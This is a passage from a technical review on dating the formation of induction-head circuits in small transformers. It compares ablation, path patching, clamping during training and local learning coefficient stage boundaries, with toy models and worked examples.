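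Singh and colleagues removed all three previous-token heads from their small image-labelling transformer. Accuracy was still 99.85 percent when they preserved the second layer's attention patterns, but it fell to 69.87 percent when they instead preserved that layer's value vectors, which determine what its heads copy, and let the patterns change. Pattern-preserving ablations across checkpoints would therefore show hardly any effect from these three heads, and so would be of little use for dating them. However, *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports that full and pattern-preserving ablation gave similar results in its experiments.

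Path patching is more specific still, because it sends the replacement to a single target. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that replacing a component's output normally affects everything downstream, so it can't show whether one component acts on another directly or through a third. Applying path patching at each checkpoint to the connection between a previous-token head and an induction head's keys would show the step at which that connection starts to carry useful information, which the K-composition score can't do. Testing every connection would take more computation than testing every head, since two layers of 12 heads contain 24 heads but 144 such connections.

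Most published evidence about timing comes from ablation, and little comes from patching in the strict sense. The closest to strict patching is *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), in which Tigges, Hanna and colleagues extracted circuits at each of the 154 checkpoints of several Pythia models. They found exact patching too slow, so they used a gradient-based approximation to choose which connections belong to the circuit, and dated it by scoring the behaviour of the heads inside it. They also warn that circuits found at early checkpoints, where the model performs poorly, are generally not meaningful. This seriously limits the method's use for dating, because circuits begin to form during this period.

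A less common method is to patch activations from one checkpoint into another. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fed the output of one checkpoint's earlier layers into the later layers of another, using 15 pairs of arithmetic problems. The results did not support a simple account in which each checkpoint's later layers work only with its own earlier layers. On an induction circuit, the same test could distinguish a checkpoint whose previous-token head doesn't yet write the right information from one whose induction head can't yet read it.

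### The ablations in small language models

Olsson and colleagues ablated every attention head, one at a time, at all 200 checkpoints of their small models. The six attention-only models have 252 heads in total, so they required 50,400 ablations, each run on 10,000 texts. The compute required grows with the number of weights to the power 1.33, so a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much. They did not run the ablations on their full-scale models.

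In the small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change until the end of training. The in-context learning score after the phase change is about −0.4 nats, so their effects should add up to nearly 0.4 nats.

Adding effects up in this way is reasonable for these models because Olsson and colleagues used pattern-preserving ablation. With frozen patterns and no MLPs, the model's output is a sum of one contribution per path through the heads, apart from a final rescaling. Removing a head subtracts the terms that contain it. The only term without any head depends on the current token alone, so it can't produce in-context learning. In models with MLPs, the output is no longer such a sum. Removing a head may shift an MLP's inputs and disrupt neurons unrelated to the head's role, or an MLP may draw on two heads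 and work nearly as well with one. Olsson and colleagues therefore call the evidence for models with MLPs only suggestive. In their six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head had the opposite effect on the ICL score, which they could not explain.

Knocking out most of the other heads *increased* in-context learning. This happens because the ICL score is the loss at token 500 minus the loss at token 50. As an invented example, suppose those losses are 3.2 and 3.6. Removing a head that supports ordinary prediction might raise them to 3.4 and 3.9, with a smaller rise at token 500 because the model can recover some of the lost information from the longer context. The score then moves from −0.4 to −0.5, which counts as more in-context learning, even though the model predicts both tokens worse. Someone dating such a head should use the loss, not the ICL score.

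These curves probably add little to the dating of the phase change. Ablation can remove only in-context learning (ICL) that the model already has. If the induction heads supply nearly all of it, their combined effect is nearly the ICL curve inverted, and the two curves pass 10, 50 and 90 percent at about the same steps. The ablations identify which heads are responsible for the change, but they do not date it independently.

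Olsson and colleagues also used a second measure. They recorded how the losses on 10,000 individual tokens changed between the start and end of the phase change, and treated this pattern of changes as a direction. They then measured how far each ablation moved the losses along it. Removing an induction head moved them backwards, as if undoing the phase change. This is good evidence that removing the heads does more than cause general damage, but the measure is defined using the start and end of the phase change, so it can't be used to date the heads.

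### A model that hardly needs any one head

Singh and colleagues ran both kinds of ablation on a two-layer attention-only transformer with eight heads per layer. Each sequence shows two labeled images, then a query image of the same class as one of them, and the model must give the query's label. The labels are assigned afresh in every sequence from a set of five, so the model must use the context. Picking one of the two visible labels at random gives 50 percent accuracy, and the finished model reached 99.99 percent.

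Heads are numbered layer:head, both counted from zero, so the head that Singh and colleagues call Head 3 of Layer 2 is 1:3. Knocking out 1:3 lowered accuracy by about 1 percent, and knocking out any other second-layer head had almost no effect. These results alone might suggest that no second-layer head matters much.

Keep-only ablation gave a very different result. Head 1:3 alone reached 98 percent, and head 1:2 alone reached 75. The seven other heads together, without 1:3, also reached about 98 percent. A 1 percent drop from removing 1:3 would leave 99, so one of the two published figures is loosely rounded. When Singh and colleagues switched the heads on one at a time in order of strength, the loss fell each time, even when 1:3 stayed off. They conclude that the heads contribute additively, and caution against relying only on knock-outs.

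The first layer also has redundant heads. Of its three previous-token heads, 0:1, 0:2 and 0:5, only 0:2 had a strong effect when removed alone. To find the others' roles, Singh and colleagues left a single head active in each layer and tested every pair, keeping the second layer's value vectors intact. Head 0:2 could support 1:1, 1:2 and 1:3, head 0:5 could support 1:1 and 1:3, and head 0:1 could support 1:3. The best pair, 0:2 with 1:3, reached 90 percent. Even this small model therefore has six working pairs, so "the date of the circuit" could mean when the first pair formed or when the last one did.

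These results describe the end of training. At every checkpoint, Singh and colleagues tested only how much the first-layer heads contribute directly to the output. They fixed the second layer's attention patterns and value vectors at their values from an ordinary run, then deleted the first layer's output, which removed only its direct effect on the prediction. Early in training this raised the loss, possibly because the first-layer heads were using skip-trigrams, simple rules that predict a token from the current one and an earlier one elsewhere in the sequence. The effect faded as the induction heads formed, and in the finished model the ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.01 points. Meanwhile, the second layer's direct contribution grew, especially after the phase change.

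The first layer still mattered in the finished model, but by a different route. The old route declined and the new one rose at different times. Deleting all first-layer outputs in the finished model and preserving only the second layer's value vectors reduced accuracy to 11 percent. This is below the 20 percent expected from random guessing among five labels, which shows that zero ablation can do more than remove information.

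### What redundancy does to a date

A small invented example shows how redundancy affects the two kinds of ablation over training. Let $a$ and $b$ be the abilities of two induction heads, each between 0 and 1, and let the model's performance be

$$P = \min(1,\; a + b).$$

Head $a$ improves steadily from step 8,000 and is complete at step 10,000. Head $b$ does the same from step 11,000 to step 13,000. Performance with both heads is $\min(1, a+b)$. Knocking out $a$ lowers it by $\min(1, a+b) - b$, and knocking out $b$ lowers it by $\min(1, a+b) - a$. Keep-only ablation gives a performance of $a$ or $b$, depending on which head is kept.

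| Step | Performance | Cost of knocking out $a$ | Cost of knocking out $b$ | $a$ alone | $b$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 13,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Knock-out ablation dates $a$ correctly as it forms, but the effect of knocking it out then shrinks and is gone by step 13,000. A researcher might infer that the model stopped using $a$ around step 12,000, although $a$ has not changed since step 10,000. Knocking out $b$ never shows an effect, so this method can't date it, and at the final checkpoint neither head seems to matter. Keep-only ablation dates both heads correctly.

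Singh and colleagues' final model is close to the last row. On a scale where 50 percent accuracy is 0 and 100 percent is 1, head 1:3 alone scores about 0.96, and the other seven heads together also score about 0.96. We therefore learn very little about when 1:3 formed from knocking it out at that checkpoint.

If the heads overlap in time, ablating $b$ may have an effect only briefly. Suppose $b$ instead starts forming at step 9,000 and finishes at step 13,000. Ablating it then reduces performance only between steps 9,000 and 10,000, with a peak reduction of 17 percent near step 9,670. Checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps would miss this effect.

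Keep-only ablation has its own problem when heads cooperate. A previous-token head with ability $p$ and an induction head with ability $q$ are better described by $P = pq$. Knocking out either one removes all of $pq$. If $p$ is complete at step 7,000, before $q$ has begun to form, and $q$ is complete at step 10,000, the two knock-out curves are identical and both give the date when the induction head formed. Keeping only one of the two heads leaves nothing. Singh and colleagues avoid most of this problem by emptying one layer at a time, so the partner in the other layer survives. Their test still can't show that the previous-token head was ready 3,000 steps earlier, but that head's attention score can.

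### Threshold, test data and choice of heads

The circuit's date is the step at which the ablation effect crosses a chosen threshold, so it depends heavily on how high the threshold is. Suppose the effect follows the illustrative curve used earlier for the ICL score, growing to 0.4 nats with its midpoint at step 12,000. A threshold of 0.02 nats gives a date of about step 9,060, and a threshold of 0.2 nats gives step 12,000. If the threshold is defined as a share of the effect, the peak effect is a safer reference than the final effect, which redundancy may have reduced to almost nothing.

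The threshold also has to exceed the damage from removing an arbitrary head. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on maths problems by about 6 percent, with a standard deviation nearly as large. Such controls can change how a result is interpreted. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found that removing previous-token heads as a group nearly eliminated the copying of repeated sequences in three models of about a billion active parameters, but in one of them, OLMoE, removing matched random heads caused most of the same damage. Dating a circuit would require such a control at every checkpoint, because a half-trained model may be more or less fragile than a finished one.

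Ablation at saved checkpoints dates whichever ability the test data measure. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on these few-shot tasks more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse held for the difference in loss between early and late tokens, at least in models above 345 million parameters. In models below 160 million parameters, removing either type affected this difference no more noticeably than removing random heads. That fits poorly with Olsson and colleagues' result for even smaller models, although the two studies used different architectures and ablations.

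Two induction heads in the same model can respond to different kinds of text. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studied the two-layer language model whose LLC stages Hoogland and colleagues mapped. It found that head 1:6 is more involved than head 1:7 in repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. If the test data contained a lot of code instead of ordinary prose, head 1:6 would therefore probably pass a threshold earlier in training.

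Removing heads as a group avoids the problem of redundancy but gives a less specific date. In the example with $a$ and $b$, removing both eliminates the ability entirely, so the effect follows the performance curve and reaches its full size at step 10,000. That is a good date for the ability, but it doesn't show when $b$ formed. Removing the heads both singly and together gives more information. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) did this at every checkpoint of Pythia-14M for two heads that help resolve ambiguous words. By the last checkpoints, removing one of them had nearly the same effect as removing both.

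Researchers must also choose which heads to ablate. Picking them at the end of training and tracking them backwards is convenient, but *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports that the induction heads present when the circuit forms overlap with the final ones by only about a third. Ablating the final heads could therefore have little effect until well after the model had learned to copy, because other heads did the copying at first. Choosing the heads afresh at each checkpoint avoids this problem, but the ablation curve may then not follow the same heads throughout.

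Fixing the number of heads to remove also affects the result. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads destroyed between 3.6 and 63.7 percent of the gain from repetition, depending on the model. If the threshold were half the gain, five heads would count as the circuit in some of these fully trained models but not in others, even though all of them can copy.

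## Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Unlike ablation at a checkpoint, clamping changes what the model learns. Singh and colleagues replaced parts of the induction circuit with perfect versions throughout training, so the model had to learn only the rest. They call this artificial optogenetics, after a technique neuroscientists use to switch chosen neurons on or off with light.

Let $L$ be the ordinary loss and $\tilde L$ the loss when the model runs with a replacement in place. With plain gradient descent and learning rate $\eta$, the ordinary and the clamped run follow

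$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t), \qquad \tilde w_{t+1} = \tilde w_t - \eta\,\nabla \tilde L(\tilde w_t).$$

A checkpoint test evaluates $\tilde L(w_t)$ using weights from the ordinary training run. Clamping during training changes the gradients, so the weights soon differ from those of the ordinary run. Times measured in this counterfactual run can help explain why the circuit takes as long as it does to form in the ordinary run, but they should not be placed on the ordinary run's time axis next to an LLC boundary.

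### Five computations, three subcircuits

Singh and colleagues divide the circuit's work into five steps. In their image-labelling task, take the sequence X 0 Y 1 X, where X and Y are images, 0 and 1 are their labels, and the correct answer is 0:

1. At the label 0, a first-layer head attends to the token before it, the image X.
2. The head copies information about X into the residual stream at 0.
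3. A second-layer head reads its inputs from the right parts of the residual stream. Its query comes from the current image, its keys from what the first-layer head wrote, and its values mainly from the labels. This step is called routing.
4. The query from the final X matches the key at 0, so the head attends to 0.
5. The head copies the label 0 to the output.

Subcircuit A consists of steps 1 and 2, which the previous-token head performs. Subcircuit B is the matching in the induction head, which consists of step 4 and the query and key part of step 3. Subcircuit C is the copying of the label to the output, which consists of step 5 and the value part of step 3. Earlier accounts of the phase change mostly looked at how the model finds the right token and treated copying it as easy.

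### What each clamp did to the loss

The obvious way to clamp the first layer is to take its weights from a finished model and freeze them. When Singh and colleagues tried this, the learning time depended heavily on where the weights came from. The second layer learned much faster when the frozen first layer came from a run with the same initialization. A first layer can write its information in many directions of the residual stream, and a second layer's initial weights seem to suit some of them better than others.

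They therefore fixed activations instead. For step 1, they made head 0:2 put all its attention on the previous token. For steps 1 and 2 together, they ran the model twice. In the first pass, the second layer received X X 0 Y X, where each label's position holds the preceding image, and they saved the resulting attention patterns. In the second pass, the second layer received the original sequence but used the saved patterns.

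Clamping everything up to the match forced head 1:3 to put all its attention on the correct label. Clamping the copying step meant using the head's attention scores for the two labels directly as the model's output scores and ruling out all other labels.

| Clamped steps | Left to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | Phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | Step 2, B and C | Phase change with a similar profile |
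| 1 and 2 | B and C | Sharper phase change, about 75,000 iterations |
| 3 (values) and 5 | A and B | Short loss plateau, then a phase change of about 50,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 3 (values) and 5 | B | Closer to an exponential |
| 1, 2, 3 (queries and keys) and 4 | C | Smooth exponential |

The word "iterations" is ambiguous. An appendix implies that the axis counts training sequences. If so, at 32 sequences per batch, 200,000 iterations would be 6,250 weight updates.

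The clamp on step 1 matters most for functional dating, because researchers often use the previous-token score as a sign that the circuit is forming. With this clamp, the model had a perfect previous-token pattern from the start, but the phase change looked much the same. So slow learning of that pattern probably doesn't delay the circuit in this model. Clamping other sets of first-layer heads gave similar results, except that learning became much slower when all eight heads had to attend to the previous token. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally make it easier for the second layer to learn to copy labels.

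Clamping step 2 as well made a large difference, but some of that difference may not come from having subcircuit A ready. An ordinary model adds information about a token and its predecessor together in one vector, and the second layer must learn to separate the two. The clamp supplies them separately. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the task easier, and argue that this makes the remaining phase change more telling. That is a fair argument for further interacting parts in B and C, but the easier task also means that the drop from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations probably overstates A's own contribution.

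The grouping assumes that a single subcircuit, learned alone, should show no phase change. C clearly meets this criterion, and B roughly does. None of the clamps leaves only A to learn, so the claim that A is a single subcircuit that forms smoothly is inferred from the other runs. The main results recurred across initializations.

Singh and colleagues also tried imperfect clamps on the attention pattern of one second-layer head, leaving the other heads active. They define a head's strength as its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. As they lowered the clamped strength from 1 to 0, the smooth exponential curve slowed down and then turned into the usual phase change. At a strength of −1, where the head attended only to the incorrect label, the curve was exponential again, because the model had learned to copy both labels and subtract the incorrect one. Fast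 learning under a clamp therefore shows that the model can use the clamped attention pattern, possibly by a different mechanism from the one it would have learned without the clamp.

They also compared clamping during training with putting the perfect patterns into saved checkpoints of the ordinary run. With both methods, they found that the model learned copying sooner than the combination of steps 2 to 5. At the checkpoints, however, even copying appeared to improve in a phase change, although a model that has only copying to learn improves smoothly.

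### A product of three factors

To explain these curves, Singh and colleagues use a toy model in which three vectors must multiply to a target. A version with three numbers is simple enough to solve by hand. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for how well the model has learned A, B and C, and let the loss be

$$\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2.$$

Each factor starts at 0.01 and follows gradient flow at unit rate, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

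$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc),$$

and likewise for $b$ and $c$. The speed at which $a$ grows depends on the other two factors. At the start $bc$ is 0.0001, so $a$ barely moves, and the same is true of $b$ and $c$. Clamping $c$ at 1 makes the initial speed 100 times higher, and clamping $b$ as well raises it by another factor of 100.

If $k$ factors are free, they stay equal by symmetry. Calling their common value $x$, the time they take to reach 0.5 is

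$$T_k = \int_{0.01}^{0.5}\frac{dx}{x^{k-1}(1-x^k)}.$$

The integral is close to $1/0.01 - 1/0.5 = 98$ for three free factors. It is $\ln 50$ plus a small correction for two, and $\ln(0.99/0.5)$ for one.

| Free factors | Each reaches 0.5 at | Product reaches 0.1 at | Product reaches 0.9 at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 98 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Two | 4.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| One | 0.7 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

With three free factors, nearly all the time passes before the product rises noticeably. At time 90 each factor has grown tenfold, to 0.1, but the product is only 0.001 and the loss has fallen from 0.500 to 0.499. The rise then takes about 2 units, much the same as in the other two rows. The scalar model therefore explains why clamping shortens the loss plateau, but not why the phase change itself shrank from 200,000 to 75,000 iterations. Some discrepancy is unsurprising because Singh and colleagues trained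 a real transformer with Adam, which rescales the gradients.

The length of the wait also depends on the factors' starting values. If they start at 0.001, the times in the second column become 998, 6.4 and 0.7. Even the ratio between a clamped time and an unclamped one therefore depends partly on initialization.

None of the clamped times is a date in the ordinary run. When $b$ and $c$ are clamped, $a$ reaches 0.5 at time 0.7, but in the ordinary run it gets there at time 98, together with $b$ and $c$. This doesn't require equal starting values. Since

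$$\frac{d(a^2)}{dt} = 2abc\,(1-abc) = \frac{d(b^2)}{dt} = \frac{d(c^2)}{dt},$$

the differences between the squares never change. If the factors start at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, then by the time the smallest reaches 0.5, the largest is at 0.5008. They rise together, and asking which of them formed first has no useful answer. A checkpoint test that sets $b$ and $c$ to 1 at each saved moment would correctly put the midpoint of $a$ at 98. What it can't show is that $a$ needs only 0.7 units when the other factors are in place.

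The clamped times show that the mutual dependence of the three factors limits formation in this model, since each factor is quick to learn by itself.

### One second-layer head at a time

Singh and colleagues also trained the model eight times, each time keeping a different one of its eight second-layer heads and removing the other seven throughout training. Every run reached nearly perfect training accuracy, but the phase change came somewhat later than in the full model. The extra heads therefore speed up learning, even though the finished model hardly needs most of them.

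Head 1:3 learned fastest alone and emerged first in the full model. This fits the idea that heads emerge in order of how quickly each can reduce the loss, but the rest of the order does not. Head 1:1 emerged second in the full model but was the third slowest to learn alone. One explanation is that 1:3 changed the conditions for later heads, either by removing most of the loss or by making it useful for the previous-token heads to form. When Singh and colleagues trained 1:3 with one other head, the loss curve was almost the same as the full model's, but the order of the phase changes still did not match the order in which the heads emerged in the full model.

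Across five initializations, heads that learned faster on their own tended to end up stronger in the full model, but this correlation was weaker than the one between a head's strength and its accuracy on its own. The time a head takes to learn alone therefore gives some indication of its role in the ordinary run, but is a poor substitute for measuring when it forms there.

### More classes and more labels

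The default task has 50 image classes and five possible labels. Increasing either number delays the phase change, but the ordinary loss curve doesn't show why. Singh and colleagues clamped two subcircuits at a time and found that more classes slowed the learning of B but not C, while more labels slowed C but not B. This makes sense because telling more images apart requires a more precise match, and more labels give the model more to copy. When they clamped only A, so that the model learned B and C together, both changes slowed learning and they could no longer separate the two causes.

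The two slowdowns are the main findings, because the clamps make the two null results unsurprising. With A and C clamped, the output depends only on how well the current image matches the two earlier images. The labels play no part in that comparison, so adding labels could hardly slow learning. Similarly, the image classes matter little when a head always attends to the correct label. The slowdowns recurred for most initializations, although in some ordinary runs the model learned with 15 labels as quickly as with 10.

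Two ordinary runs can therefore form their circuits equally late for different reasons. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. If they are right, the two-layer language model with the LLC stages may form its circuit earlier than it would with a standard vocabulary, because its own is small.

### Smeared keys and attention maps

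The smeared-key models of Olsson and colleagues mix the previous token's key into each key, which is close to clamping subcircuit A. Smearing also removes some of the routing, because both parts of the mixture are ordinary keys and the induction head does not have to learn to read a separate signal from an earlier head. This may be why smearing makes in-context learning appear earlier, whereas a perfect previous-token pattern alone did little in the experiments of Singh and colleagues.

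The smeared-key experiment also tests whether the circuit is the main source of in-context learning. If it were one of several comparable sources, part of the improvement might move earlier while the rest stayed at its original time. The results fit the prediction that the improvement moves with the circuit. Olsson and colleagues are more cautious about larger models. They take the experiment to show that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, which leaves room for other mechanisms.

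*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) intervened on attention in a simpler task. A transformer with one layer and one head reads a list of 16 numbers and must output the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. Its loss plateaus and then drops suddenly, while the share of attention on the correct positions rises gradually, starting when the loss is still nearly flat. Even for a single head, attention would therefore give an earlier date than the loss.

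Multiplying the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start of training made the model converge sooner. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. In other experiments, parts of the model were frozen at their final values and the rest was trained from scratch. Freezing the embeddings and the weights that determine the attention map removed the plateau. Freezing the MLP did not, and neither did freezing the embeddings together with the output layer.

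This result can be reconciled with the weak effect of a perfect previous-token pattern. The one head in the addition task selects the numbers that the answer depends on, so its counterpart in the induction circuit is the second-layer head. Fixing that head's attention on the correct label also removed the loss plateau. When the first layer has a perfect pattern, the second layer still has to learn where to attend. However, Gopalani and Hu froze weights, which Singh and colleagues found to be an unreliable way of measuring how long the other parts take to form.

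### Context length and the order of formation

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derive how the time an induction head takes to form depends on context length. Their model is a simplified two-layer transformer that reads $N$ item-label pairs and must give the label of one of the items. Each layer's output is appended to the residual stream instead of added, so signals never overlap. They prove that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, 19 numbers are enough to describe the whole of training.

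In their experiments, only three of the 19 grew large, and these correspond closely to subcircuits A, B and C. $\alpha$ controls attention from each label to the item before it, $\beta$ controls the match between the query and the correct label, and $\gamma$ controls the copying of that label to the output. Removing the other 16 left the curves almost unchanged and slightly sped up learning.

For the three numbers alone, Muşat and colleagues define emergence as the time at which a number first reaches 1/2. They prove that the order is always $\gamma$, $\beta$, $\alpha$, with times that grow as

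$$T_\gamma = \Theta(N), \qquad T_\beta = \Theta(N^2), \qquad T_\alpha = \Theta(N^2),$$

where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to constant factors, for large $N$". Doubling the number of pairs should thus eventually make the circuit take about four times as long.

The order follows from how untrained attention behaves. An untrained head spreads its attention over the whole context, so its output already contains the correct label, diluted by a factor of about $N$. Copying this average to the output gives a lower loss than predicting zero, so $\gamma$ starts to grow at a rate proportional to $1/N$. Once copying is in place, attending to the correct label reduces the loss further. The untrained first layer also dilutes the information needed for the match, so $\beta$ grows at a rate proportional to $1/N^2$. Once both copying and matching are in place, training pushes strongly on the first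 layer, and $\alpha$ soon grows too.

This contradicts the product model, in which no factor can be learned before the others, because a factor near zero in that model blocks the signal entirely, while untrained attention lets a weak signal through. Singh and colleagues' ordinary run shows some of both behaviors. Before the phase change, their model gives equal weight to the two labels in the context, as copying without matching would. But first-layer heads contribute directly to the output at that point, so they, rather than subcircuit C, may be doing this early copying.

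The proof also assumes orthogonal inputs and a query that always refers to the last pair, so the quadratic law may not carry over to language. Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite effect in language models, where doubling the context size makes induction heads form in about 35 percent fewer training steps. The two studies measure different things. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, a longer context adds distractors, but the model still has only one prediction to learn from. A longer passage of real text also adds predictions, and more repetitions for the model to exploit.

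When a circuit forms can also depend on something outside it. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), each image class kept the same label throughout training, so a model could also memorize the labels. Small two-layer models first learned to use the examples in the context, then switched to a hybrid strategy that combines memorized labels with a check of which labels are present. Both strategies use the same second-layer heads. The experiments suggest that in-context learning could not emerge quickly unless the hybrid strategy was slowly developing alongside it. Muşat and colleagues found no such help from outside the circuit, but their task leaves nothing to memorize. Natural text contains much that a model can memorize, so a clamped run that isolates the circuit could miss part of what determines when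 it forms in a language model.

### LLC curves for clamped runs

Clamping could test whether an LLC boundary is related to the circuit. In the language model, the circuit forms during LM3 and LM4. If the boundaries of these stages mark its formation, a clamp that makes the circuit form earlier should move them by a similar amount. A boundary that did not move would have to mark something else. The run that learns only C would be particularly useful because its loss shows no phase change. If its LLC curve still had a plateau followed by a sharp rise, that would show the pattern does not require interacting subcircuits.

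Nobody appears to have published LLC curves for clamped runs. Comparing them with curves for unclamped runs would require closely spaced checkpoints from both, with the same initial weights and data order. The sampler would also have to keep the clamp in place while it perturbs the weights, because otherwise it would measure the unclamped loss, which the clamped run's weights were not trained to reduce.

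Even then, only the timing of the curves would be comparable between runs, not their height, because weights that the clamp bypasses cannot affect the loss and so add nothing to the LLC. Clamping can also change the estimated LLC when the exact LLC stays the same. In the product model, the exact LLC at the solution $a=b=c=1$ is 1/2 whether three, two or one factors are free, because only the product matters. But the curvature there is 3, 2 and 1 respectively, so the sampler settings used for the language model would give estimates of about 0.20, 0.15 and 0.09.

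The small image-labelling transformer would be the easiest model to start with. An ordinary run took Singh and colleagues about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, and clamped runs took less time. Clamping a language model is harder, because the right attention pattern is defined only where the current token has occurred before. At every other position, the experimenter would have to decide what the head should do.

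Changing the training data avoids this difficulty. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) measures susceptibilities in a language model of about 3 million parameters, close in size to the one with the LLC stages. A susceptibility is how much the expected loss from perturbing one component, such as an attention head, responds to a small change in the data. If $\chi$ is the matrix of susceptibilities and $dh$ is a change in the data weighting, the predicted structural change is $d\mu = \chi\,dh$. Inverting this relation gives the reweighting that should produce a desired change. Upweighting the tokens most strongly associated with the induction circuit made it form earlier, and downweighting them delayed or prevented it.

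LLC curves for an accelerated and a delayed run of this kind would test the stage boundaries without any clamp. The LLC depends on the data distribution, so the estimates for all runs should use the same text, though this would leave the reweighted models further from a minimum of the loss that the sampler uses.

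## Stage boundaries compared with circuit scores in one language model

Hoogland and colleagues measured LLC stages and circuit scores on the same training run, so the two kinds of date can be compared directly. Their model has two layers with eight attention heads each, no MLPs and about 3.4 million weights, three quarters of which are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They trained it for 50,000 steps on a subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Each step used 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the learning rate was constant.

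Each training step covers about 102,000 tokens, so LM3 and LM4 together span 0.67 to 1.74 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues place the phase change in their small models at 1 to 3 billion tokens. The two ranges overlap, and the earlier start here may be related to the learning rate, which Olsson and colleagues raised over the first 1.5 billion tokens.

### The order of events

Heads 0:1 and 0:4 eventually become the circuit's previous-token heads, and heads 1:6 and 1:7 become its induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues mostly assign changes to stages rather than to individual training steps, and they plot the scores on a logarithmic time axis, so the timeline can date several changes only to an interval.

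| Change | Measured by | When | Compared with the boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions come closest to two-token statistics | Bigram score | About step 900 | Coincides with the end of LM1 |
| Loss starts to depend on token positions | Ablation of the positional embedding | About step 900 | Coincides with the end of LM1 |
| Future induction heads start to read from first-layer heads | K-composition score | Near step 900 | Leads the end of LM2 by about 5,600 steps |
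| Model learns common sequences of three and four tokens | n-gram score | During LM2 | Falls between boundaries |
| Heads 0:1 and 0:4 attend more to the previous token | Previous-token score | Rises through LM3 and LM4 | Follows the end of LM2 |
| Heads 1:6 and 1:7 attend to the token to be copied | Prefix-matching score | Rises in LM4 | Follows the end of LM3 |
| Model gains more from context | ICL score | Falls in LM4 | Follows the end of LM3 |

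The bigram score compares the model's predictions with how often each token follows another in the training data. It reached its minimum near step 900, only 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. After that, the predictions moved away from these statistics as the model learned to use more than the current token. Wang and colleagues, who use the same stages, report that the model also learns sequences with gaps during stage LM2.

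The ablation in the table removes the positional embedding, the learned vectors that indicate where each token stands in the text. Hoogland and colleagues set these vectors to zero and measured the loss at 13 positions between 1 and 1,000. The ablation made a negligible difference at every position until the end of LM1, after which the loss curves with and without it separated. This ablation date coincides with a geometric date, but it concerns the positional embedding. For the induction circuit, Hoogland and colleagues rely on attention, composition and ICL scores and report no head ablations.

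The positional embedding has some bearing on the circuit because a previous-token head needs position information to attend to the token just before the current one. By step 6,400, 94.2 percent of the variance among the position vectors lay along a single direction, so the vectors were arranged roughly in a line. Hoogland and colleagues think this makes it easier for a head to attend to recent tokens. The arrangement was in place just before LM3, the stage in which the previous-token heads start to form, but nobody has shown that it determined the timing.

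### Wiring before attention

The K-composition scores give by far the earliest date. Heads 1:6 and 1:7 begin to compose with first-layer heads near the start of LM2, thousands of steps before they attend like induction heads. This composition begins before any measurable change in the prefix-matching score or the ICL score. Hoogland and colleagues conclude more broadly that the foundations of the circuit appear before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns, which is slightly too strong because they also report some increase in previous-token attention during LM2.

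K-composition is the right kind of connection to look for. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports a replication in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In his two-layer models, K-composition with the previous-token head dominated the induction head's matching. The previous-token head copied information into a new part of the residual stream, and the induction head's matching weights translated it back into the usual token representation.

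However, the early rise is not specific to the circuit, because the future induction heads begin by composing with first-layer heads in general. Their scores with the other first-layer heads drop only in later stages, while their scores with 0:1 and 0:4 persist. The weights at step 900 or soon after therefore don't yet show which pairs will form the circuit.

The absolute score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If the two heads' weight matrices have random orientations in a residual stream of $d$ dimensions, the expected squared K-composition score is $1/d$. This model has 256 dimensions, so unrelated heads would score about

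$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{256}} \approx 0.06$$

instead of zero. The axes of the published plots run only to 0.20, so this baseline is a substantial part of the visible range. If many heads start to use the same few directions of the residual stream, all their scores can rise above the baseline together.

A more specific date would come from the difference between two scores, for example

$$K(0{:}1,\,1{:}6) - K(0{:}0,\,1{:}6),$$

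where head 0:0 serves as a control. Hoogland and colleagues plot 0:0 for comparison, so the necessary measurements exist. The step at which this difference starts to grow would date the selection of a particular previous-token head. It would probably come later than step 900, since the drop in the other heads' scores does.

### Where the working circuit falls

*The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same study, gives the clearest account of the order of the later changes. The previous-token scores of heads 0:1 and 0:4 begin to rise in LM3. The prefix-matching scores of heads 1:6 and 1:7 begin to rise in LM4, when the ICL score also drops. The 2024 version also defines prefix matching as attention from the later [A] to [B], which suggests that the different wording in the 2025 version is a slip.

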